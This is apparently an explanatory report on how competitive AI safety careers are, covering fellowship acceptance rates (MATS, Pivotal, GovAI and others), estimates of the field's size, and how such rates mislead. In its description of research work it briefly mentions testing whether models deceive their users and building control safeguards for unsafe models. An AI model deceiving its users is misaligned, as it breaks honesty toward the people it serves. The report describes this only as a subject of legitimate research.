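# Competition for careers in AI safety: applicants, fellowships and jobs in technical alignment and AI governance

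## The routes into AI safety work and how competition for them is measured

AI safety is research and policy work to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. People enter the field by two main routes. Technical alignment, also called technical AI safety, is research and engineering to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. AI governance is research, policy and institutional work on how companies and states develop, regulate and use AI. Both routes are young and small, and their fellowships and employers get far more applicants than they take, yet the employers report that they cannot find the people they need.

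The most widely quoted figure for competition in AI safety is the acceptance rate of a single programme. Readers can easily mistake this for a person's chance of entering the field, but the two can differ by a factor of six.

### What people on each route do

Technical alignment divides roughly into empirical and theoretical work. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers with social impact, describes the empirical side as mostly programming and machine-learning engineering on existing models. An empirical researcher might spend a week designing and coding a test of whether a model deceives its users, then interpreting the results. Others work on interpretability, which means tracing why a model produces its outputs, or control, which means building safeguards that hold even if the model is unsafe. Theoretical researchers spend much of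 their week proving theorems or developing mathematical frameworks, often about systems that do not exist yet. Theoretical posts are scarcer, and most of those below research lead are probably in universities.

Research leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, and the vast majority have a PhD. More junior contributors carry out the research, and programming is the skill they need most. According to a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, reported by 80,000 Hours, anyone who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shares the team's interests is probably worth interviewing as a research engineer.

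Governance work is harder to picture because it is so varied. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring in the field, Żurek (2026) says it includes legal research, policy research that needs technical knowledge, advocacy and lobbying, compliance work, and writing internal policies at AI companies. Much of the time is spent writing memos and reports, explaining technical matters to non-specialist officials, and maintaining working relationships with people who disagree with one another. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* sorts the field into six categories: government work, policy and strategy research, industry work, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing and evaluation, and international coordination.

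Some governance posts also have entry requirements that have little to do with ability. Żurek points out that people working on American policy usually have to spend time in Washington, and those working on European policy in Brussels, and that certain government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant PhDs are particularly useful in Washington, but that a job that proves real knowledge of the technology is often more valuable than a generic policy background.

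The two routes share most of their employers:

- AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ both safety researchers and policy staff.
- Nonprofits do a good part of the independent research. METR, which tests what advanced models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on control, are two of them.
- Universities, among them Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, house academic research groups.
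- Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute hire engineers and policy specialists side by side.
- Think tanks, for instance the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), produce policy research.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* adds ordinary US federal agencies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA, to the list. It warns that a governance job at an AI company may bring real influence over how the company handles risk but may also help the company build more powerful systems.

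The technical and governance routes overlap. Someone who designs safety tests for a regulator does technical work for a governance purpose, and technical researchers sometimes move into policy, where few people have their training. All these organisations also need generalists to work in operations, programme management, recruitment or communications. Generalists belong to neither route, and far fewer training programmes exist for them.

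### From first course to first job

Newcomers to research usually take a series of increasingly long and demanding training programmes, starting with an introductory course. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists courses on AGI strategy and frontier AI governance from the training organisation BlueDot, as well as ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London for engineers moving into alignment. ARENA pays for travel and accommodation, and publishes its full curriculum for those who do not get a place.

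The next step after the course is a part-time project under a mentor. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is online and unpaid. Applicants choose from a list of projects and answer each mentor's questions in short essays. A good project gives the newcomer a piece of work to show and someone who can vouch for it.

The third step is a full-time fellowship, a fixed-term programme, usually paid and mentored, in which newcomers do a research project and build a track record. Larkin calls mentored research programmes the most common route into a research role for people outside the field. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). According to MATS (2026), its Winter 2027 cohort runs for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month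 on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. Mentors come from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Applications closed on 6 September 2026, more than four months before the start.

Governance has a similar step. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered fellows three months to carry out a research project of their choice, attend seminars and Q&A sessions with experts, and get to know researchers and practitioners.

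The last step is a job, although intermediate posts have begun to appear between fellowships and permanent employment. MATS now runs a salaried residency of six to 24 months for researchers with their own research agendas. Larkin reports that it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and can take up to 30 residents annually.

Many people skip steps. 80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers to apply for empirical contributor posts straight away, and reports that exceptionally talented people have switched from other quantitative fields in under a year. For others the order matters a lot, because each programme selects applicants on evidence they gained in the one before. Most programmes recruit only once or twice a year, for short periods, so a person who misses a round may wait six months or longer for the next.

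### How many people work in the field

There is no official count of people working in AI safety. The most detailed public tally, done organisation by organisation in September 2025, came to about 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety and about 490 in governance and other non-technical work, or roughly 1,100 in all. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time post, or several part-time posts that add up to one.) The comparable total for 2022 was about 400. Żurek searched for a 2026 figure in late April of that year, found no reliable estimate, and listed it among the things somebody ought to publish.

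The 2025 tally is a rough estimate based on websites and informed guesses, and many of its entries are round numbers. Some are too high. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, though one researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks in question, and it lists the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once at 10 and once at 40. Other entries are too low. The tally lists 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of the center's researchers counted about 18. It has little coverage of Chinese institutes and omits academics who work on safety problems without using the label.

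The largest uncertainty concerns the AI companies. The tally includes 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, reports a much higher figure of 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, produced the estimate at Olson's request by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all called it too low but declined to supply a better one. However, Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, participants in bug-bounty schemes, and fellows on temporary contracts.

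Replacing the tally's entries for the companies with the Glass.ai figure raises the total to just under 1,400. A range of 1,100 to 1,500 full-time workers seems reasonable for early 2026, though the true number could well be higher because of gaps in the coverage of academia and China.

The field is much smaller under a stricter definition. *PSA*, a forum post of June 2026, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, since most of the safety community does evaluations, control, policy and other indirect work. One researcher replied that "a few hundred people" do what he considers direct alignment work, including efforts to supervise and understand today's models. They disagreed mostly about whether lessons from current systems will apply to far more capable ones, which can't be settled by counting people. The broad definition is more useful to job seekers because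 evaluation and control teams also hire.

One year's fellowship graduates may outnumber everyone in the 2025 tally. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and guesses that the number finishing governance fellowships each year is in the mid-hundreds. The comparison is loose because some people complete two programmes and others join employers that the tally missed, but competition for jobs after the fellowship would not be surprising.

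### What an acceptance rate measures

An acceptance rate is the number of offers divided by the number of applications, but a programme can count each in more than one way. It can count applications begun, applications completed or distinct applicants, and it can count offers made or places filled.

The acceptance rate for MATS's Summer 2025 round depends on which applicants are counted. The programme accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants and about 7% of those who completed all stages, which suggests that about 390 of every 1,000 first-stage applicants did not finish the process. If they withdrew, MATS never compared them with other applicants, so 7% is closer to the rate a persistent applicant faced. If MATS had already rejected them, 4.3% is the fairer figure.

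The time applications take probably helps explain why people drop out. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending about 60 hours applying to seven programmes around a single season. The MATS application for the following winter took 22 hours: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular research streams, two on a coding test and three on a trial task for a mentor.

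This record comes from one person, and the acceptance rates in it are hearsay, but it shows how the different counts can differ. The applicant applied to five projects at SPAR, which makes one person, one general application and five project applications. SPAR first rejected all five. Two mentors were surprised by the news and got in touch, and the applicant secured a place after contacting Kairos, the organisation that runs the programme. An acceptance rate calculated on the day of the rejections would have been slightly different from one calculated a few weeks later.

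The odds depend just as much on the stage at which counting starts. For the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, yeedrag believed that about 20% of applicants reached the second round, 3% reached the final interview and 1% received an offer. On those figures, an applicant's chance of an offer is one in a hundred at the start and one in three at the final interview. The first figure is useful to someone deciding whether to apply, but nearly irrelevant to someone deciding whether to spend a week preparing for the final interview.

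The number of offers can also differ from the number of places. The seven applications led to three offers, from SPAR, ERA and Astra, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley. The applicant accepted Astra's offer and withdrew from a fourth programme, LASR Labs in London, before its final interview. ERA's offer counts towards its total whether or not someone else later took the place. LASR had an application that ended without an offer, although it had not rejected the applicant. Places can also stay empty because, as Żurek notes, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

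### One pool, six programmes

The most important distortion comes from people who apply to several programmes at once. Suppose the same 3,000 people apply to six fellowships with 100 places each. Each fellowship accepts 3.3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 600 of the 3,000 people, or 20%, get in somewhere.

That second figure is the per-person success rate, the share of distinct people who get at least one place in a season, however many applications each sends. It equals the acceptance rate times the average number of applications per person, divided by the average number of offers per successful person. In the example, that is 3.3% times six, divided by one.

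The last term in the formula is easy to overlook. If all six programmes chose the same 100 people and made no further offers, those 100 would hold six offers each and the success rate would fall to 3.3%. If each programme drew its 100 names by lot, a few people would get more than one offer, and about 18% would get at least one. Nobody can hold two full-time fellowships on the same dates, so people with several offers choose one and decline the rest. If the programmes fill every declined place from further down their lists, the share of people placed returns to 20%. The more declined places they leave empty, the lower that share is.

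The table shows how both rates change with the pool. All six programmes fill their 100 places in every row except the second.

| The pool | Rate each programme reports | Share of people who get a place |
|---|---|---|
| The same 3,000 people apply to all six; nobody takes two places | 3.3% | 20% |
| All six make offers to the same 100 people and refill no places | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Another 3,000 people, none with a realistic chance, apply to all six | 1.7% | 10% of everyone, still 20% of the original 3,000 |
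| 1,500 of the original 3,000 who had no realistic chance stay away | 6.7% | 40% |
| Two seasons with 3,000 applicants each; 1,500 of the second group are returning after a rejection | 3.3% each season | 27% over the two seasons |
| Everyone who fails reapplies until successful; 600 newcomers join each season | 3.3% each season | Everyone, after five seasons on average |

Acceptance rates count returning applicants again each season, so they can understate a person's chance of eventually getting a place. In the fifth row, the two seasons have 6,000 applicants in total, but only 4,500 different people, who share 1,200 places. In the last row, 600 people get a place and leave the pool each season, and 600 newcomers replace them. The pool stays at 3,000 and every programme's acceptance rate stays at 3.3%, although nobody is turned away for good. In any real field, some people give up, run out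 of money or take other jobs. Still, a low acceptance rate may partly reflect applicants who wait several seasons for a place, rather than applicants who never get one.

Applicants with no realistic chance lower the reported acceptance rate without making it harder for others to get in, though they do take up reviewers' time. Many applicants seem to fall into this group. Żurek found that most governance fellowships received plenty of applications, but at least a few admitted fewer people than they had room for. She reads this as a possible sign that too few applicants met the basic requirements. A shortage of available mentors could also explain the unfilled places.

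Self-selection, by contrast, can raise a programme's acceptance rate without making it easier to enter, because a long form, two references and a coding test deter people who doubt their chances. Ranking programmes by their acceptance rates is therefore unreliable. One applicant, yeedrag, had heard that MATS accepted about 8% that winter, and believed ERA's figure was about 1%. The MATS application required 22 hours of work and ERA's three and a half. By these rates, ERA was eight times as hard to get into, yet it made yeedrag an offer and MATS did not. One case proves little about either programme, but this is what one would expect if a quick first form attracts many more casual applicants.

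The real applicant pools surely overlap, but it is uncertain how closely they resemble the example. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, complains that organisations often recruit for very similar skills and that each puts the same people through a full selection process. Some programmes have made it easier to apply to more than one. Astra, for example, accepts the coding score and references that a candidate has already submitted for MATS. But few people can apply everywhere, because dates clash, some programmes want researchers and others policy specialists, and visas or family rule out certain cities. If people sent three applications on average instead of six, a 3.3% acceptance rate would mean that at most 10% of them got in somewhere.

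An average success rate also doesn't predict one person's chances. A pool with a 20% success rate may include some people whom most programmes would take and many more whom none would. Applying to six programmes multiplies the chances of a candidate between these groups, whose result depends on which mentor reads the form, but does almost nothing for someone who lacks a skill that all six require.

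### "More competitive than Ivy League schools"

Żurek writes that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, "which makes them more competitive than Ivy League schools." The 3% figure comes from her own research, which was unpublished when she wrote, and she gives no Ivy League figures for comparison. The most selective Ivy League colleges have admitted around 4% of undergraduate applicants in recent years, so a fellowship with a rate below 3% does reject a larger share of its applications.

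The claim fits the most oversubscribed fellowships but may not hold for the rest. Larkin cites estimates from May 2026 that put acceptance rates at roughly 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, close to 20% for part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which had more than 2,000 applications. MATS, the best-known programme, accepted 4.3% of applicants in Summer 2025 by its stricter count and about 7% by the other, which makes it about as selective as the Ivy League or somewhat less so.

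School-leavers and fellowship applicants both apply to several places at once, so for both groups the chance of getting in somewhere is higher than any single acceptance rate. Reapplying affects the comparison more. Most school-leavers apply in one year and enrol wherever they got in, whereas a rejected fellowship applicant can try again at the next round, often within months, and each attempt counts as a new application.

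The two applicant pools also form in different ways. School-leavers can compare their grades, and usually their test scores, with those of students admitted to Ivy League colleges, but fellowship applicants have no similar way to judge their chances. The fellowship programmes also encourage applications from people who might otherwise not apply. MATS says that it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook and welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Astra tells applicants that it does not require prior work in AI safety. There are good reasons to invite these applications, but they lower the acceptance rate by adding to the number of applicants. Some governance fellowships may also be leaving places empty because too few applicants meet the basic requirements, which does not happen at Ivy League colleges.

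Getting into a fellowship that accepts 4% of applicants could be harder than getting into a university that accepts 4%, because the university chooses among eighteen-year-olds, while fellowship applicants include graduates, doctoral students and working engineers, many of them very good. yeedrag put the average MATS applicant's score on the coding test at 540 out of 600, and reported that most people with full marks still did not get in. Acceptance rates alone cannot show which is harder, since they do not measure how strong the applicants are.

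## Competition for technical alignment fellowships

MATS is the only technical alignment fellowship that has published enough data to track competition over several years. It accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications, then 4.3% in Summer 2025 and 5.7% in Summer 2026. The decline since 2022 is clear, but the small rise from 2025 to 2026 is harder to interpret because MATS changed its application process between those two rounds.

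### MATS from 2022 to 2026

MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors for the first open round. The acceptance rate was 33%, which implies fewer than 100 applicants. Eighteen months later, in Winter 2023–24, MATS took 63 of 429 applicants, or 15%. Applications more than quadrupled in that time, while the number of places doubled.

The next five cohorts received 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Winter rounds attract fewer applicants than the summer rounds before them, so growth is best measured between rounds in the same season. Applications rose by 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025, by 52% from summer 2025 to summer 2026, and by 48% between the two winter rounds.

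| Round | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 95 (calculated) | 31 fellows | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 fellows | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 completed | missing | missing |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 completed | missing | missing |
| Summer 2025 | about 2,280 first forms (calculated); 1,454 completed | 98 fellows | 4.3% of first forms; 6.7% of completed |
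| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 completed | missing | about 8% (hearsay) |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers, 120 fellows planned | 5.7% |
| Autumn 2026 | missing | missing | missing |
| Winter 2027 | missing | offers due in November 2026 | missing |

MATS has two application counts for Summer 2025, and whether applications rose or fell by Summer 2026 depends on which one is used. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, which is 6.7% of the 1,454 completed applications. The lower rate of 4.3% implies that about 2,280 people submitted at least the first form. For Summer 2026, MATS counts 2,203 applicants after removing seven duplicates.

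The 2,203 applications should probably be compared with the 2,280. Mentors used to review their own applicants, so completing an application generally meant writing answers for particular mentors. In Summer 2026, MATS moved those questions to the last stage, which applicants reached only after passing two rounds of central screening, yet it still classed all 2,210 applications as completed. If we count initial forms in both years, the number of applications hardly changed and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7%. If "completed" meant the same thing in both years, applications grew by half and the rate fell from 6.7% to 5.7%.

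A smaller mismatch is that the 2026 rate is based on offers, while the 2025 rate seems to be based on fellows who took part. If it were based on the 120 fellows that MATS planned for Summer 2026, the 2026 rate would be 5.4%. The drop since 2022 is far too large for these differences in counting to explain.

MATS does not appear to have published applicant numbers for its two latest rounds. The Autumn 2026 cohort began on 28 September. Winter 2027 has no acceptance rate yet because mentors are reviewing applications through October and MATS sends offers in early to mid-November. MATS's *Autumn 2026* introduced two new tracks, in biosecurity and in founding and field-building, so the totals, when published, will include people who would never have applied for alignment research.

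Competition among mentors grew too. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for Summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for Winter 2025–26. In Summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 took part. The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows per mentor in Summer 2022, whereas MATS's *Summer 2026* describes plans for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Each mentor is therefore likely to take on only one or two fellows, although mentors in some groups share theirs.

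### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The detailed figures for Summer 2026 come from 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, on a website that names no author or publisher. Whoever wrote them had access to anonymised application records, mentors' private evaluations and plans for the next round, so they are probably the work of MATS (2026) or someone working for it. The tables are more reliable than the commentary, which contradicts them in several places.

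MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* tracks the whole applicant pool through the process. The last column below, calculated from its counts, is the most relevant to applicants.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Chance of an offer from this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 6.3% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% | 15.7% |
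| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 66.7% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | |

At the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and ticked the research tracks that interested them. A language model then removed 212 applicants, fewer than one in ten, for clearly falling below a minimum standard. Either few applicants were clearly unqualified, despite the low acceptance rate, or the standard was very low.

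The largest cut came next, before any mentor had looked at an application. It removed 1,187 people, about 60% of those who had passed the first screen. MATS intended this: it had recruited widely and needed to shrink the pool to a size that mentors could read. A language model marked each applicant's materials against set criteria, and for the Empirical track MATS combined the marks like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

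The technical execution mark was a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%, or 17.5% of the total score), software engineering (30%, or 10.5%) and mathematics (20%, or 7%). MATS also adjusted the research mark for relevance. Research close to a stream's subject counted in full, research in a neighbouring area counted for 85% of its mark, and distant research for 60%. MATS welcomes people from other fields, but at this stage a physicist with full marks on everything could score at most 80% of what an equally good alignment researcher could.

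About 600 people with the highest scores in the Empirical track advanced, along with others from the remaining tracks. The 804 people who reached the third stage then applied to streams, which are research projects or agendas led by one or more mentors. Of these, 285 received no invitation to a work test or interview. Another 330 received at least one, but no stream included them in its final ranking. The remaining 189 either got offers (126) or went on the waiting list (63).

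Applicants do most of the work in this last group of stages, where five in six still left without an offer. The odds may have been slightly worse, because MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people at the third stage instead of 804, without explaining the difference. On that count, the chance of an offer was 12%. Chances were uneven on either count, as mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of the group.

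MATS records that 108 people accepted, or 86% of those with an offer, and that 66 of them went to one of their three favourite streams. If MATS chose much the same people as rival programmes and those people preferred the rivals, many more would have declined. The acceptance rate is only weak evidence of how far the applicant pools overlap, though, because MATS may win most of the people who hold two offers.

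A quarter of the applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. If two-thirds of ranked applicants got offers, as is usual, then about 10% of returning applicants and 4% of first-timers got one, so the overall offer rate of 5.7% describes neither group well.

Part of that gap arose before mentors saw the applications. At the third stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning Empirical applicants and 14.6% of new ones. Returning applicants were thus 1.8 times as likely to be ranked, though the commentary treats the two rates as not very different. Returning applicants may have become better researchers or learned how to fill in the form. Or perhaps only people who had come close applied again, in which case the difference in rates would overstate how much reapplying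 helps an ordinary rejected applicant.

*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a post by someone admitted to the Autumn 2026 cohort, shows how many rejections can precede one acceptance. It records 35 to 40 hours of work, including about 4,500 words of answers for nine streams. Eight streams rejected the applicant, as Astra and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship had already done. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer, and MATS's statistics count all this as one application and one acceptance. The applicant had no machine-learning experience on their CV and had scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test.

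### Which tracks were hardest to enter

The Summer 2026 round had five tracks, two of them in governance. Applicants could tick as many as they liked.

| Track | Applied | Passed first screen | Reached stream review | Ranked | Offers | Offers per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 341 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
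| Theory | 687 | 600 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 402 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 214 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

Compute Infrastructure had the lowest pass rate in the table at the first screen, at the central cut and overall. Theory had the highest rate at only one step, when streams ranked 33% of the Theory applicants they reviewed, compared with 23% for Empirical. Theory then lost that lead because fewer than half of its ranked applicants received an offer. These figures contradict MATS's commentary, in which MATS says that Theory and Compute Infrastructure let people through at higher rates than Empirical at most stages.

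The rows overlap considerably. The 2,203 applicants ticked 3,465 boxes, about 1.6 each, and the offers column adds up to 186 although MATS made only 126 offers. Someone who ticked both Empirical and Theory and then joined an interpretability project is counted as an offer in both rows. The number of places for theorists could therefore be much smaller than the 36 offers in the Theory row.

Comparing applicants who ticked Empirical with those who did not avoids the overlap. Subtracting the Empirical row from the totals leaves 520 people who did not tick it, of whom 19 (3.7%) received offers, compared with 6.4% of those who did. Streams ranked the two groups at almost the same rate, 8.1% for those who did not tick Empirical and 8.7% for those who did. Most of the difference arose after ranking, when 73% of the ranked Empirical applicants got an offer but only 45% of the other ranked applicants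 did.

If mentors ranked only people they would have been content to work with, then applicants outside the Empirical track lost out because there were few places, not because they were weaker. Mentors in the smaller tracks may instead have ranked more applicants per place. Either way, the Empirical track had both the most applicants and the best odds, so the number of applicants is a poor guide to how hard it is to get in.

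Acceptance rates can differ more within a track than between tracks. In Winter 2023–24, the only round for which MATS has given the range across mentors, rates ranged from 2.6% for the most popular or demanding mentor to 33% for the least.

### Figures for other technical fellowships

No other technical fellowship has released anything comparable. Some give the number of places, a few give an acceptance rate, and several give neither.

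Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, is one of the more open programmes. It says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants, and that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. Pivotal had 15 places in 2024, 38 in 2025 and about 25 in its summer 2026 cohort. A 3% acceptance rate would mean about 830 applicants for that cohort.

The only public acceptance rate for the Anthropic Fellows Program is Larkin's estimate of about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, or a little over 30 places. That estimate probably describes one round, and the programme has become much larger than that, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Anthropic has not said how many people apply now, so it is impossible to tell whether the extra places have made entry easier. Anthropic also accepts applications on a rolling basis, with an 18 October deadline for the January cohort, so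 it is less clear which applications a single round's acceptance rate would cover.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship's first cohort started on 14 September 2026 and finishes on 5 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Applications closed on 3 May, the same day as Pivotal's, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. It did not announce the number of places or applicants.

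SPAR, the part-time online programme, reports that in its Fall 2025 round it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five. Its most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five. Applying to more projects seems to help, but less than one might expect if every application had the same independent chance of success. If people in the first group sent one and a half applications on average and people in the second sent four, a 13% success rate in the first group would then imply about 31% in the second. The actual figure of 20% could mean that mentors tend to turn down the same people. It could also mean that most of the first group sent two applications and most of the second sent three, since independent chances would then give 19%.

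The table lists the available figures. Those marked "published" come from the programme itself, and those marked "estimated" come from someone else or are derived from other numbers.

| Programme | Latest dates | Places | Applicants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months; apply by 18 October for January (published) | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 (published) | More than 2,000 in one round (estimated) | About 1.6% (estimated) |
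| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (published) | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Pivotal | 29 June to 28 August 2026 (published) | About 25 (published) | About 830 (estimated) | Around 3% (published) |
| ERA | Missing | Missing | Missing | About 1% (estimated, by one applicant) |
| SPAR | Fall 2025 (published) | About 300 in one recent round (estimated) | Missing | 13% with one or two project applications, 20% with three to five (published) |
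| Astra | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| LASR Labs | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| ARENA | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

These rates fit badly with the programmes' reputations. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts MATS, Astra and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships at the top level, and ERA, Pivotal, LASR Labs, ARENA and SPAR one level down, among programmes for a first piece of mentored research. Yet Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants and ERA perhaps 1%, compared with 5.7% at MATS.

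The levels are rough. The author filled in the grid with the help of an AI model and described the placements as partly guesswork, and one commenter objected strongly to seeing SPAR in the same box as ERA. Still, Pivotal and ERA may reject a larger share of applicants than MATS does, so they may not be safer alternatives for a newcomer. Part of the reason may be that quick forms attract casual applicants. Pivotal has cut its main form to under an hour for most people and each mentor's questions to 15 to 30 minutes.

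### Whether entry is still getting harder

Many people trying to enter AI safety believe the field is competitive. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, written by someone who had found the field hard to navigate as a newcomer, describes technical alignment and governance as "increasingly competitive" and gives this as a reason to look for neglected work elsewhere.

Staff at Pivotal disagree. Their rough guess is that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have stayed about level for two years, because the number of places has grown along with interest. They think the best applicants have become stronger, but the weakest applicants who get a place are about as strong as before.

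MATS's record supports them only for the most recent part of that period. Its acceptance rate fell from 15% in Winter 2023–24 to either 6.7% or 4.3% in Summer 2025, depending on the count. It has since moved to 5.7%, a much smaller change by either count, and the unconfirmed 8% for the winter in between doesn't suggest another steep fall. Competition at MATS, measured by the acceptance rate, seems to have stopped rising quickly in 2025.

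Rejections can rise sharply even when the acceptance rate stays the same. If Pivotal accepted 3% of applicants in both 2024 and 2025, it rejected about 485 when it had 15 places and about 1,230 when it had 38. Some of those people applied in both years. At MATS, 366 applicants did not get a place in Winter 2023–24, and 2,077 had no offer in Summer 2026.

The applicants may also have become stronger. The share of MATS applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in Summer 2024 to 28% in Winter 2025–26, while the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. MATS's commentary describes the opposite trend, but the table is again more reliable. The recorded shares for Summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so the apparent drop in doctoral applicants to 8% is more likely a gap in the data than a real change.

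Stronger applicants should produce stronger fellows, but mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2025–26. This fits the guess at Pivotal that the standard for admission has held steady, but it is weak evidence, because the mentors changed and may also expect more of their fellows each year. People who know the programme well disagree about whether fellows have improved. Some are convinced that each cohort has been more capable than the one before, and others that the typical fellow now understands less about why AI might be dangerous. They value different abilities, and a cohort could easily have improved at machine learning while getting worse at strategy.

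The Anthropic fellowship began in 2025 and the OpenAI fellowship in 2026, and MATS has expanded from two cohorts a year to three. The chance of entering the field through some technical fellowship may therefore have improved since 2025, even though no single programme became easier to enter. Nobody can confirm this without a count of distinct applicants across programmes. The new places may equally have gone to people who would have won one a few months later anyway, or have attracted enough new applicants to cancel the gain.

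## Competition for AI governance fellowships

The governance fellowships that publish applicant numbers accept a much smaller share of applicants than MATS does. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 18,000 applications and 81 fellows for the year, or one fellow for about every 220 applications. MATS made one offer for every 17 or 18 applicants in Summer 2026. Yet at least a few governance programmes have left places empty, perhaps partly because many governance places suit only people who can live in a particular city or work for a particular government.

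### What governance programmes prepare people for

Governance programmes vary more than technical ones, because the jobs they lead to vary more.

GovAI's Seasonal Fellowships mostly train researchers, and GovAI recommends the Research Track to people who expect to produce or use policy analysis in their jobs. In summer 2026 it added a track for other kinds of work, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited people with experience in communications, advocacy, events, operations or fundraising, as well as researchers who wanted to change direction. Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships*, a repost of the latest call, still directs people who want to explain research to policymakers to the Research Track, because GovAI's researchers do their own policy engagement.

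*AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, from the nonpartisan think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists tasks that include reviewing legislative drafts and working on technical guidelines. Fellows meet a mentor and an IAPS manager every week.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, offers a fellowship that is closer to a job. It places experts in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026) and funds them there for one to two years. Candidates therefore have to suit a host office as well as Horizon.

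Horizon also runs a part-time, remote Career Accelerator. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists several groups of intended participants, including mid-career professionals who need money and contacts while they move into AI policy, and academics who want to try policy projects alongside their research.

Talos prepares people for policy careers in the European Union. None of these programmes seems to place fellows directly in AI companies, but GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the destinations of its 2025 fellows.

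Governance programmes also want people who could have applied for technical ones. *Techies Wanted*, a guide for people with science and engineering backgrounds, argues that most AI policy roles do not require long political experience or unusual social skills. It describes an influential policymaker who did not know that adapting an existing model takes only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. After learning this, the policymaker came to favour restrictions on openly releasing some models. The story is second-hand, but it shows why a congressional office might prefer an engineer to another policy graduate.

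### Applicants, places and dates

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. She gives a range partly because some programmes have governance mentors only in certain rounds. MATS is one of several programmes that take both technical and governance fellows.

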